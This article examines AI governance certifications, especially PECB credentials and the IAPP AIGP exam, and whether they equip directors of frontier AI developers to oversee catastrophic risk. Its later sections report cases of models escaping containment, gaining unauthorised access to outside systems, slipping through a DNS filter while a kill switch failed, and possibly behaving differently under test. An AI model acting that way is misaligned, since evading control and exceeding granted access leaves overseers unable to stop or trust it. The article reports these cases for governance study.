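# AI governance certifications and AI courses for company directors: what they test and whether they cover catastrophic risk

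## What a credential attests and what a board oversees

AI governance is the set of policies, roles and checks through which an organisation decides how to build or use artificial intelligence and who answers for the results. Professional bodies, training companies and business schools sell credentials in AI governance and in the related subjects of AI auditing, AI risk and board oversight of AI. Sellers and holders tend to call all of these credentials "certifications", though some require work experience and a supervised exam and others require only attendance.

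The loose usage does little harm in most hiring. It matters more in choosing directors for a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), because some of the risks its board faces could kill large numbers of people. A nominating committee (the directors who propose new directors), an investor or a lawmaker may look to a credential for proof that a candidate can handle those risks. Whether the credential is proof depends on what it attests and what a director of such a company has to do.

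### Four kinds of certificate

The most demanding kind is certification of persons, a renewable credential that an independent body awards after assessing someone's competence. The international standard for it is ISO/IEC 17024. In the third edition, ISO (2026) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results" and ties each certification to a scope, the "specific job(s), role(s) or function(s)" that the holder can perform, such as welding or leading an audit. The credential expires after three years, according to *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from the Irish National Accreditation Board (INAB). A certifier may suspend or withdraw it sooner if the holder's competence lapses, according to *ISO/IEC Standard 17024*, a web page from the International Accreditation Service (IAS), an American body.

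A certificate programme is a course followed by a test of what that course taught. The usual standard for these programmes is the American ANSI/ASTM E2659. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* distinguishes this kind of test from a certification exam, which is "independent of a specific learning event" and measures what candidates know, wherever they learned it. The test in a certificate programme is "linked directly to the learning event". A pass is therefore evidence that someone learned one course's syllabus, and if the course left out biological weapons, the test did too.

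A certificate of completion ranks below both, because it shows only that someone finished a course with no test or a nominal one. iTeh Standards' *ASTM E2659-18* distinguishes the programmes it covers from certificates of attendance for this reason.

The company PECB (Professional Evaluation and Certification Board) sells both certifications and certificate programmes. In a footnote to its *Certified Artificial Intelligence Manager Candidate Handbook* (2026), PECB uses "certified" only for people who meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 17024 and "certificate holder" for those who complete a programme under E2659. It adds that completing such a programme does not make a person "certified, licensed, accredited, or registered" for any occupation or profession.

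The people PECB does certify don't get a licence either. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* describes its certifications as "not a license or simply a membership". A licence needs a law behind it. INAB gives the example of welding. The European directive on pressure equipment requires people who make permanent joints to be officially approved, and certification under ISO/IEC 17024 is one way to get that approval. An AI credential would work like that for directors only if a legislature, a regulator or a contract made it a condition of serving on a board.

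The remaining kind of certificate goes to an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certifiers audit companies against it under different rules from those for certifying people. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the certifier TUV UK cites ISO/IEC 17021-1 as the standard for these audits. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that accreditors in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands had all now approved it for this work.

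A person can be an "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor" and a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so "ISO 42001" on a candidate's CV could mean that the candidate passed an exam or that a former employer passed an audit. The company's certificate is evidence about its procedures, not about what its directors know. More certificates for organisations are probably coming. California set up a state-recognised framework for AI audits in 2026 through AB 1405 and SB 813, joining Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

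### Who checks the certifier

Anyone can issue a certificate, so careful buyers look for accreditation, an outside check on the body that awards the credential. PNAC, Pakistan's national accreditor, quotes the formal definition, in which a third party attests to a body's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific assessment work. For example, PECB certifies people, and an accreditor such as UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assesses PECB. Accreditors cooperate internationally through Global ACI, which took over from two older organisations in January 2026, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. The American accreditor ANAB accredits certificate programmes under E2659, according to ANSI's *Standard Practice for Certificate Programs*.

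Accreditation covers how a certification scheme is designed as well as how its exams are run. According to INAB, a scheme's developer must involve suitable experts and represent the affected parties without letting any one interest dominate. The developer must also carry out a job analysis, which means listing the job's tasks, working out the competence each one needs, and confirming that the exam content fits. The certifier needs procedures for running its exams consistently, and it must manage the conflict of interest that arises when one company both trains and certifies. Accreditation therefore indicates that the syllabus came out of a systematic study of some job.

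However, the scheme's owner decides which job the credential is for. ISO allows a certifier to own the scheme, and PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* is one that the certifier wrote itself. An accreditor can confirm that an exam for lead auditors reflects what lead auditors do, but nothing in the process would lead it to ask whether the same exam suits a director of a frontier developer. When PECB (2026) announced in August that UKAS had accredited its two ISO/IEC 42001 credentials, Leanie Du Toit of UKAS described the assurance in similarly limited terms, saying that the schemes run "competently, consistently and impartially".

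Accreditation also applies to individual credentials, which is easy to miss when a company displays an accreditor's logo on its home page. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for PECB, issued on 3 November, lists six credentials: two in information security, two in quality management, and the Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS has accredited the two AI credentials only since 18 August 2026. The schedule does not include the Certified Artificial Intelligence Manager, although PECB describes that scheme as complying with ISO/IEC 17024. Both can be true, since a company can follow a standard without any accreditor having checked a particular credential against it. Another accreditor may also have checked this one, because PECB's *Accreditations and Affiliations* lists American, French and Korean accreditors as well, each with its own schedule. An older American schedule,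 from IAS (2024), ran until January 2026 and covered subjects from anti-bribery to environmental management, but no AI credential.

These schedules cite two editions of the standard. UKAS's November schedule for PECB still cites the 2012 edition, which is acceptable because accredited certifiers have until 27 March 2029 to move to the 2026 edition, according to the transition policy of IAS (2026). The new edition adds requirements about artificial intelligence, but they concern a certifier's use of AI in its own work, such as supervising exams, and do not prescribe what an exam about AI should contain.

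In the introduction to the 2026 edition, ISO distinguishes cases that justify a certification scheme from cases where "other forms of qualification are more appropriate". A board seat may well belong in the second group, because job analysis works best where tasks are stable and observable, and much of a director's work is judging matters that come up only once.

### What directors do

According to the OECD's *Principles of Corporate Governance*, corporate governance involves "a set of relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and stakeholders". The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and many governments use its principles as a reference for company law. The board's role is to supervise. Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, question executives, approve the limits within which executives may act, and decide on risks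 large enough to threaten the company or the public. Most directors work part-time and see the company mainly through papers written by its managers.

At a frontier developer, one of those papers might concern a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could give substantial help with serious harm such as building a biological weapon. Specialists run the test and compare the result with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and when training or release must stop. Executives then tell the board that the model was below the framework's threshold and recommend releasing it.

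The director's job is then to ask how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out, whether anyone outside the company repeated the test, how close the result was, and whether the executives would really have held the model back if it had gone the other way. A director needs to recognise a weak answer and know what the board can do about it, but does not need to be able to design the evaluation. These skills differ from those needed to plan an audit or manage an AI project, so an exam in either might not test them.

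Boards can hire advisers for this, as they do for tax or pensions, but someone on the board still has to notice that the company needs advice, choose an adviser who is independent of the executives, and recognize when the adviser's reassurance is poorly supported.

### Developers and deployers

A deployer is an organisation that uses AI systems in its own work, whether or not it built them. A hospital that buys diagnostic software and a bank with a customer chatbot are both deployers. Deployers far outnumber frontier developers, so a company that sells exams has a strong commercial reason to write them for deployers.

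PECB aims its AI Manager credential at people including project managers, business leaders, compliance officers and IT consultants. The syllabus includes "build vs. buy" decisions, security requirements for vendors and the use of Power BI, a Microsoft tool for charts and business data. In PECB's August announcement, its chief operating officer, Artan Mustafa, argued that the focus in AI had shifted from building models to operating them, and that this "moves the hard questions out of the lab and into governance and audit". That seems right for a bank, but it is close to backwards for the board of a frontier developer, because many of its hardest questions still arise in the lab: whether to train a more capable model, what the evaluations found, and whether staff may use the model before the public does.

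The law now separates the two groups as well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called the act unusual because it places duties on the developers of models and not on the businesses that use them with customers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

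Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others, so a frontier developer deploys models constantly without being a "deployer" in the sense that exam syllabuses use. It is also a deployer in that sense when its own staff work with its models. A course module on "deployment risk" could therefore be about releasing a model to millions of people or about installing somebody else's product, and readers can't tell which from the title alone.

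### What counts as catastrophic

In ordinary use, catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that a model contributes to mass death or injury or to extreme damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. SB 53 turns the idea into a legal test. The act, in the copy that AGORA publishes, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above a threshold, where something the developer does with a frontier model, from building and storing it to using or releasing it, would "materially contribute" to that harm. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above one billion dollars. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

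- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

A risk must meet both halves of the act's definition. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the casualty threshold and weapons assistance together as though either were enough, and it gives the threshold as "50 or more" people when the act requires more than 50. A lending model that treats a million applicants unfairly is a serious failure but falls outside the definition. So does a chatbot that harms many users one at a time, because no single incident crosses the threshold. The definition covers risks, so it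 can apply even if nobody has died.

The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It excludes information from a model if substantially the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model).

On a plain reading, the act has a gap around hacking. Suppose a criminal group steers a model through each step of an attack that does two billion dollars of damage. Because a human supervised the conduct, none of the three descriptions seems to fit unless the model also evaded its user's or developer's control. Such an attack would still be a catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense, and a director ought to worry about it whether or not the act covers it.

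Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it, roughly matches the third item on the list. It is probably the least familiar item to a director from banking or retail, where software can fail but does not evade human control. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes risks from frontier models that were hypothetical before the act passed and have since become documented concerns, including models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer,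 but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

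## How to check whether a syllabus covers catastrophic risk

An exam syllabus usually lists a few broad competencies, such as "manage AI risk", with narrower items under each. Few of those items will use the phrase "catastrophic risk", so a reader needs to know which subjects to look for. The best guides are the documents that frontier developers write for regulators and their own staff, since directors of these companies will have to question what the documents say.

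The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes its safety chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies four "systemic risks", the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models:

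- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet both the Code and California's SB 53, has the same four categories as the Code: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. SB 53 includes all of these except manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. An exam question about deepfakes in an election falls under the Code's manipulation category, but the harm it covers is less severe than mass death or extreme damage.

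Directors need to know the four risks and how developers measure and contain them. The checklist below covers both, with other wording that a syllabus might use.

| Subject | Other wording to look for | Question that would reach the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat models | risk scenarios, misuse, CBRN uplift | Which route to mass harm does this assessment leave out? |
| 2. Capability thresholds | risk tiers, critical capability levels | How close is the model, and has anyone moved the threshold? |
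| 3. Dangerous-capability evaluations and their limits | elicitation, red-teaming, sandbagging | Could the model do better than it did in the test? |
| 4. Loss of control | misalignment, deception, shutdown | Are we safe because the model is well behaved or because it is still too weak to do harm? |
| 5. Safeguards against misuse | classifiers, jailbreaks, trusted access | Who can use the model without the safeguards? |
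| 6. Security of model weights | model theft, exfiltration, insider threat | Who could copy the weights, and would we notice? |
| 7. Internal use | internal deployment, automated research | What can our unreleased models reach? |
| 8. Incident reporting | serious incident, critical safety incident | How did we find this, and what could the search have missed? |
| 9. Outside review | third-party evaluation, independent assessment | What did we keep from the reviewers or stop them publishing? |
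| 10. The decision to stop | pause, residual risk, safety case | Who can stop a training run tonight, and does the switch work? |

### Threat models, thresholds and tests

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about. If it leaves out a route to that harm, later tests may miss the route too. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not support it. Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that models could speed up AI research substantially before they automated it fully. Anthropic also relied on a survey about how people at the company used the model, and METR found that the survey summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion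 because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. A director who read only the February report would have seen a reassuring conclusion with weak support.

Thresholds turn a threat model into a rule, and Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed that model at CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was also below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect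 a sudden jump in capabilities in advance.

A board paper could reduce all this to "below CB-2", leaving out the uncertainty and the threshold's history. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Such updates may be justified, but a director needs to know whether a model stayed below a threshold because of its abilities or because the threshold changed. Crossing a threshold also doesn't always mean danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

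A director can learn the limits of the tests behind these judgments without laboratory training. OpenAI treats a one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting may get more out of the same model. It also says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, which is consistent with the first position only if the testers tried hard. The effort behind a low score therefore matters as much as the score. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August assessment that this may be more common than it believes.

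### Control, safeguards and security

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

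This is probably the best case for requiring directors to know something about loss of control. Reassurance based on a model's weakness stops being valid as models improve, and Anthropic released two new versions of Mythos between the start of September and mid-November. A director who heard only that an outside evaluator agreed with the company would have missed this. More testing might not settle the matter quickly, because there are no established methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them.

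Safeguards against misuse are easier to understand. The common mistake is to ask whether they exist instead of where they are applied. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. It first deployed models with them in May 2025, but they did not cover its contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During those eleven months, a director who asked whether the company had such classifiers could have been truthfully told that it did, without learning about the gap.

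A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A thief with the weights could avoid both the safeguards and the application. OpenAI protects its unreleased weights with encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and staff screening. Much of this is ordinary information security, which many exams cover, so directors can check whether a syllabus applies it to model theft.

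Many governance courses start their coverage when an organisation buys a system or launches a product, which is late for a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline during a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A board that reviewed only planned releases would not have discussed that model.

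OpenAI revised its controls after that incident and described them in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The paper has separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Isolation then offers less protection, so the company depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage, and a director could most usefully ask for evidence at those points.

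### Incidents, outside review and stopping

Reporting deadlines are easy to test in an exam. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. But a company can only report incidents it has found. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Knowing the deadlines would not have helped a director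 spot the gap in July, but asking how the company had chosen the transcripts might have.

Outside reviews differ in how much the evaluator can see and publish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Directors can ask the company for the full version.

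OpenAI's September pause shows why a syllabus check needs a separate item on the decision to stop. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

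OpenAI now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. The control works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each researcher to write a stop function. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the models escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. A director who read in September that "automatic shutdown is in place" would have needed to ask when anyone had last tested it.

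A company's own policy can also lead it to stop training a model. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links those delays to the Hugging Face incident and to tests suggesting that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability requires safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Directors on that committee therefore need to know enough to challenge a decision executives have already made.

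Directors may soon have more safety documents to read. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

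### Counting the questions

Certifiers often publish an exam blueprint that gives the number of questions for each competency but not for each item under it. A reader who wants to know how many questions concern catastrophic risk therefore has to estimate. If a competency has *q* questions and *n* syllabus items, of which *k* are relevant, the expected number of relevant questions is

*q* × *k* / *n*

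The formula assumes that examiners spread their questions evenly, so each item gets *q* / *n* questions. Adding the results for every competency gives an estimate for the whole exam.

Suppose a competency has 12 questions and six items, and one item is about the misuse of models to build weapons. If the questions are spread evenly across the items, the expected number on weapons is two. But the blueprint specifies only the total for the competency, so the examiners could write anywhere from zero to 12 questions on weapons.

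The minimum is above zero in two cases. If every item is relevant, all *q* questions are relevant. If the certifier promises at least one question per item, the minimum is *k* and the maximum is *q* − (*n* − *k*), which gives one and seven in the example. If the blueprint gives a range for *q*, the minimum uses the low end and the maximum uses the high end. Without a promise to cover every item, if the examiners picked an item at random for each of the 12 questions, about 11% of exams would have no question on weapons, since (5/6)^12 is roughly 0.11.

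The result depends heavily on which items are considered relevant, so counting twice is useful. The strict count includes only items that plausibly name catastrophic risk, such as "loss of control", "CBRN misuse" or "systemic risks of general-purpose models". The generous count adds general items that could apply to catastrophic risk, such as "carry out an AI risk assessment" or "respond to incidents". An item on manipulation belongs only in the generous count unless it links manipulation to mass harm. If two of the other five items in the example are general, the generous count is 12 × 3 / 6, or six questions.

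An item that mentions catastrophic risk alongside bias and privacy counts in full, which favours the credential. In most exams the true number is probably closer to the strict count, because a question on "AI risk assessment" written for deployers is more likely to be about a biased hiring tool than a biological weapon.

### When the words are missing or misleading

A syllabus can cover a subject without using its usual name. "Misalignment" and "unsafe autonomous behaviour" may both refer to loss of control, and a short item such as "emerging risks" may stand for a whole chapter of the textbook. If a search for "catastrophic" finds nothing, it is therefore worth looking further.

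Familiar terms can also mislead, because their meaning varies between sources. In the Code, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk from the most capable models. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses it for harm that arises when AI interacts with other complex systems and no single actor is clearly responsible. In banking, it usually means the collapse of the financial system. CeSIA also gives a rough threshold for "catastrophic" of at least 10% of the world's population, far above the one in SB 53.

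The best way to find out what a syllabus item means is to read the official textbook, if there is one. A chapter that explains capability thresholds and works through an example is good evidence that the exam could test them, but a passing mention is weak evidence. If the certifier draws its questions from the textbook and the textbook doesn't cover a subject, the exam probably doesn't either.

Sample questions can help show how examiners interpret a general syllabus item. If every sample question on "risk assessment" concerns privacy or bias, the generous count probably overstates coverage of catastrophic risk. But a small sample is weak evidence. If 5% of all questions concerned catastrophic risk, a representative set of 40 would still contain none about 13% of the time. If 10% did, that chance would fall to about 1.5%. Certifiers also choose sample questions partly for teaching or advertising,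 so a set may not be representative.

### What a pass shows

Passing an exam may be weak evidence that someone understands catastrophic risk, even if the exam has plenty of questions on it, so the first thing to check is the pass mark. On a 100-question exam with a pass mark of 70%, a candidate can miss 30 questions. If six questions concern catastrophic risk, a candidate could get all six wrong and still pass, unless the certifier also sets a minimum score for each competency.

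It also matters whether the questions test recall or judgment. A candidate can memorise the answer to "Which threshold concerns novel weapons?" A judgment question might describe a model that scored just under its biology threshold, in a single test without tools, and ask what the board should request before approving release. Multiple-choice exams can include such questions, but they take more effort to write because the wrong answers have to be tempting. An open-book format is less of a weakness than it may seem, since directors can look things up too. An open-book exam with hard scenarios is better evidence of judgment than a closed-book exam on definitions.

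Retakes weaken the evidence that a pass provides, particularly if the certifier reuses questions. A candidate with a 40% chance of passing on each attempt has a 78% chance of passing within three attempts, without learning anything in between. A nominating committee could ask how many attempts a candidate needed, though few certificates will show it.

Certifications usually last three years, which is a long time in this field. An exam taken at the start of 2026 would not have covered the Hugging Face incident or OpenAI's new containment. Renewal fixes this only if it requires new learning about these subjects. If a certifier accepts any 20 hours of professional training, someone could renew by studying only data protection.

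Experience requirements need the same scrutiny. Five years in "AI-related work" could mean running dangerous-capability evaluations or managing the purchase of a chatbot. The certifier's definition of qualifying work, and whether anyone checks applicants' claims, matter more than the number of years.

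## The IAPP AI Governance Professional exam

The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) is a credential from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit membership body founded in 2000. IAPP became known for certifying data protection professionals, and it expanded into AI in 2023 with a syllabus and a training course. IAPP (2024) announced the exam on 5 March 2024, and candidates could first take it that April at the association's privacy conference.

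The AIGP exam has no prerequisites, according to IAPP's candidate handbook (2024), so a certificate holder may never have worked on AI or governance. IAPP advises candidates to plan at least 30 hours of study (*Certification FAQs*). The exam costs $799, or $649 for IAPP members (*AIGP Exam*). Those prices have not changed since the exam launched.

The number of people who hold the credential is less clear. IAPP gives only a combined figure of more than 41,000 people across all its certifications, and three of its four programmes are about privacy. The news site AlgeriaTech puts the number of AIGP holders below 4,000, but IAPP's certification pages don't confirm that. More than 4,000 people had signed up for the training before the exam opened, so AlgeriaTech's figure may be out of date or may include trainees who don't hold the credential.

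The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions. Candidates have two and three-quarter hours, at a test centre or at home with a remote supervisor. Only 85 questions count towards the score, according to IAPP's exam information page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. The other 15 are unscored, and certifiers commonly use such questions to try out new material. In 2024 about 30% of the questions belonged to case studies. Some questions now require several answers, such as three out of five, with no credit for a partly correct choice.

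The pass mark is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. A board of experts decides how many of the scored questions a candidate must get right, and IAPP sets that number at 300 on the scale. IAPP warns that a score of 300 doesn't mean 60% of answers were correct. It doesn't tell candidates how many questions they answered correctly. No section has a minimum score.

The credential lasts two years, a year less than most. To renew it, holders report 20 credits of continuing education on subjects in the syllabus and either pay $250 or keep up an IAPP membership. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) calls the 20 credits an annual requirement, but the store page and the 2024 handbook list 20 credits for the whole two-year term.

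The rules for earning credits in that IAPP handbook are fairly loose. An hour of an AI podcast or web conference earns one credit, up to 12 per term, and 40 pages of reading about AI earn another, up to five. Work can earn up to seven. Someone who spent two years red-teaming a frontier model's safeguards could claim the same seven credits as someone who drafted a company's chatbot policy, and the renewed credential wouldn't show which of the two they had done.

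The AIGP is in form a certification of persons, because it is renewable and the exam does not depend on a particular course. However, it lacks the accreditation that some of IAPP's other credentials have. IAPP's general candidate handbook (2025) lists four privacy credentials that the American accreditor ANAB has accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, and IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* names the same four. The handbook puts the AIGP in a separate, unaccredited group that IAPP runs under "the same rigorous policies and procedures". Readers of the FAQs could easily miss that the AIGP is unaccredited, because the FAQs describe ANAB's recognition of IAPP's certifications in general terms. The AIGP is also missing from the US Defense Department's list of qualifications for cyber posts, as the training company Training Camp points out in *What is AIGP*.

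### Four domains

IAPP calls its syllabus the Body of Knowledge. Version 2.1 has been in force since 2 February 2026. It has four domains divided into 13 competencies, and each competency has a handful of "performance indicators", the items that the questions test. IAPP promises that the exam will include nothing outside this document, so if no item could cover a subject, the exam doesn't test it.

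Domain I covers what AI is, why it needs governance, who in an organisation is responsible for it and which policies should apply over a system's life. Domain II covers existing laws that apply to AI, such as those on privacy, discrimination and product liability. It also covers laws written specifically for AI, and standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

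Domain III covers developing AI, and Domain IV covers deploying it. Domain III gives the AIGP an advantage over exams written only for deployers. In IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), the version before the current one, each of the two domains had 21 to 25 questions, so Domain III's topics of building, training, testing and releasing AI probably made up more than a quarter of the scored exam.

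But a "developer" here is any organisation that builds an AI system. The first item in the 2025 version of Domain III is to define "the business context and use case", and later items cover recording where training data came from and testing for bias. All of this would be familiar to a bank that builds its own credit model. No item covers whether a company should train a more capable model at all.

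IAPP also uses Bloom's taxonomy to describe the thinking its questions require. The taxonomy ranks six mental skills: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The exam mostly tests the first four. When executives recommend releasing a model, a director needs the fifth, evaluating, which includes justifying a decision and judging or criticising an argument. A nominating committee can therefore learn little from a pass about whether the candidate can spot a weak argument.

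The IAPP study guide has three sample questions. In one, the candidate has to choose whether the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment is to understand the return on investment, the potential benefits and harms, the computing power needed or the design components. The correct answer is the benefits and harms. Many people could get this right without studying, because the word "impact" suggests the answer.

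The other two sample questions ask what makes a system explainable and which measures to track once a model is in use. None of the three concerns catastrophic risk, but even if the topic made up 10% of the exam, there would be a 73% chance that three random questions didn't include it. IAPP's practice exam would be better evidence, since it has 100 questions that experts wrote to match the real exam's depth.

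### How many questions could concern catastrophic risk

The terms "catastrophic", "frontier", "systemic risk" and "loss of control" do not appear in version 2.1, so the count has to be done item by item.

Two items belong in the strict count. The first, in competency I.A (why AI needs governance), requires candidates to identify the kinds of risk and harm that AI poses, with "misalignment with objectives" as an example. The second, in II.C (laws written for AI), covers the rules for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable of these models because of their systemic risks, so a question on this item could plausibly cover those duties.

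The generous count adds four more items. Competencies III.C and IV.C each have one on periodic testing, with red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as an example. IV.C also has one on predicting and reducing unintended uses and one on being able to deactivate a system. Multiplying each competency's questions by its share of relevant items gives these estimates:

| Competency | Questions | Items | Strict count | Generous count |
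|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.A Why AI needs governance | 4–6 | 4 | 1 item: 1.0–1.5 | 1 item: 1.0–1.5 |
| II.C Laws written for AI | 6–8 | 6 | 1 item: 1.0–1.3 | 1 item: 1.0–1.3 |
| III.C Release, monitoring and maintenance | 8–10 | 6 | none | 1 item: 1.3–1.7 |
| IV.C Deployment and use | 9–11 | 7 | none | 3 items: 3.9–4.7 |
| Total | | | about 2–3 | about 7–9 |

The blueprint's ranges for the whole exam add up to 77–93 questions, with a midpoint of 85. Since the exam always has 100 questions, the ranges must refer to the scored ones. The strict count is therefore about 2–3% of the scored exam, and the generous count is about 8–11%.

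IAPP doesn't promise a question on every item, so an exam could have none on the two strict items. The most it could have is 14, if every question in I.A and II.C came from the strict item in each. If I.A has five questions, II.C has seven and the examiners choose items at random, about 7% of exams would have no question on either strict item.

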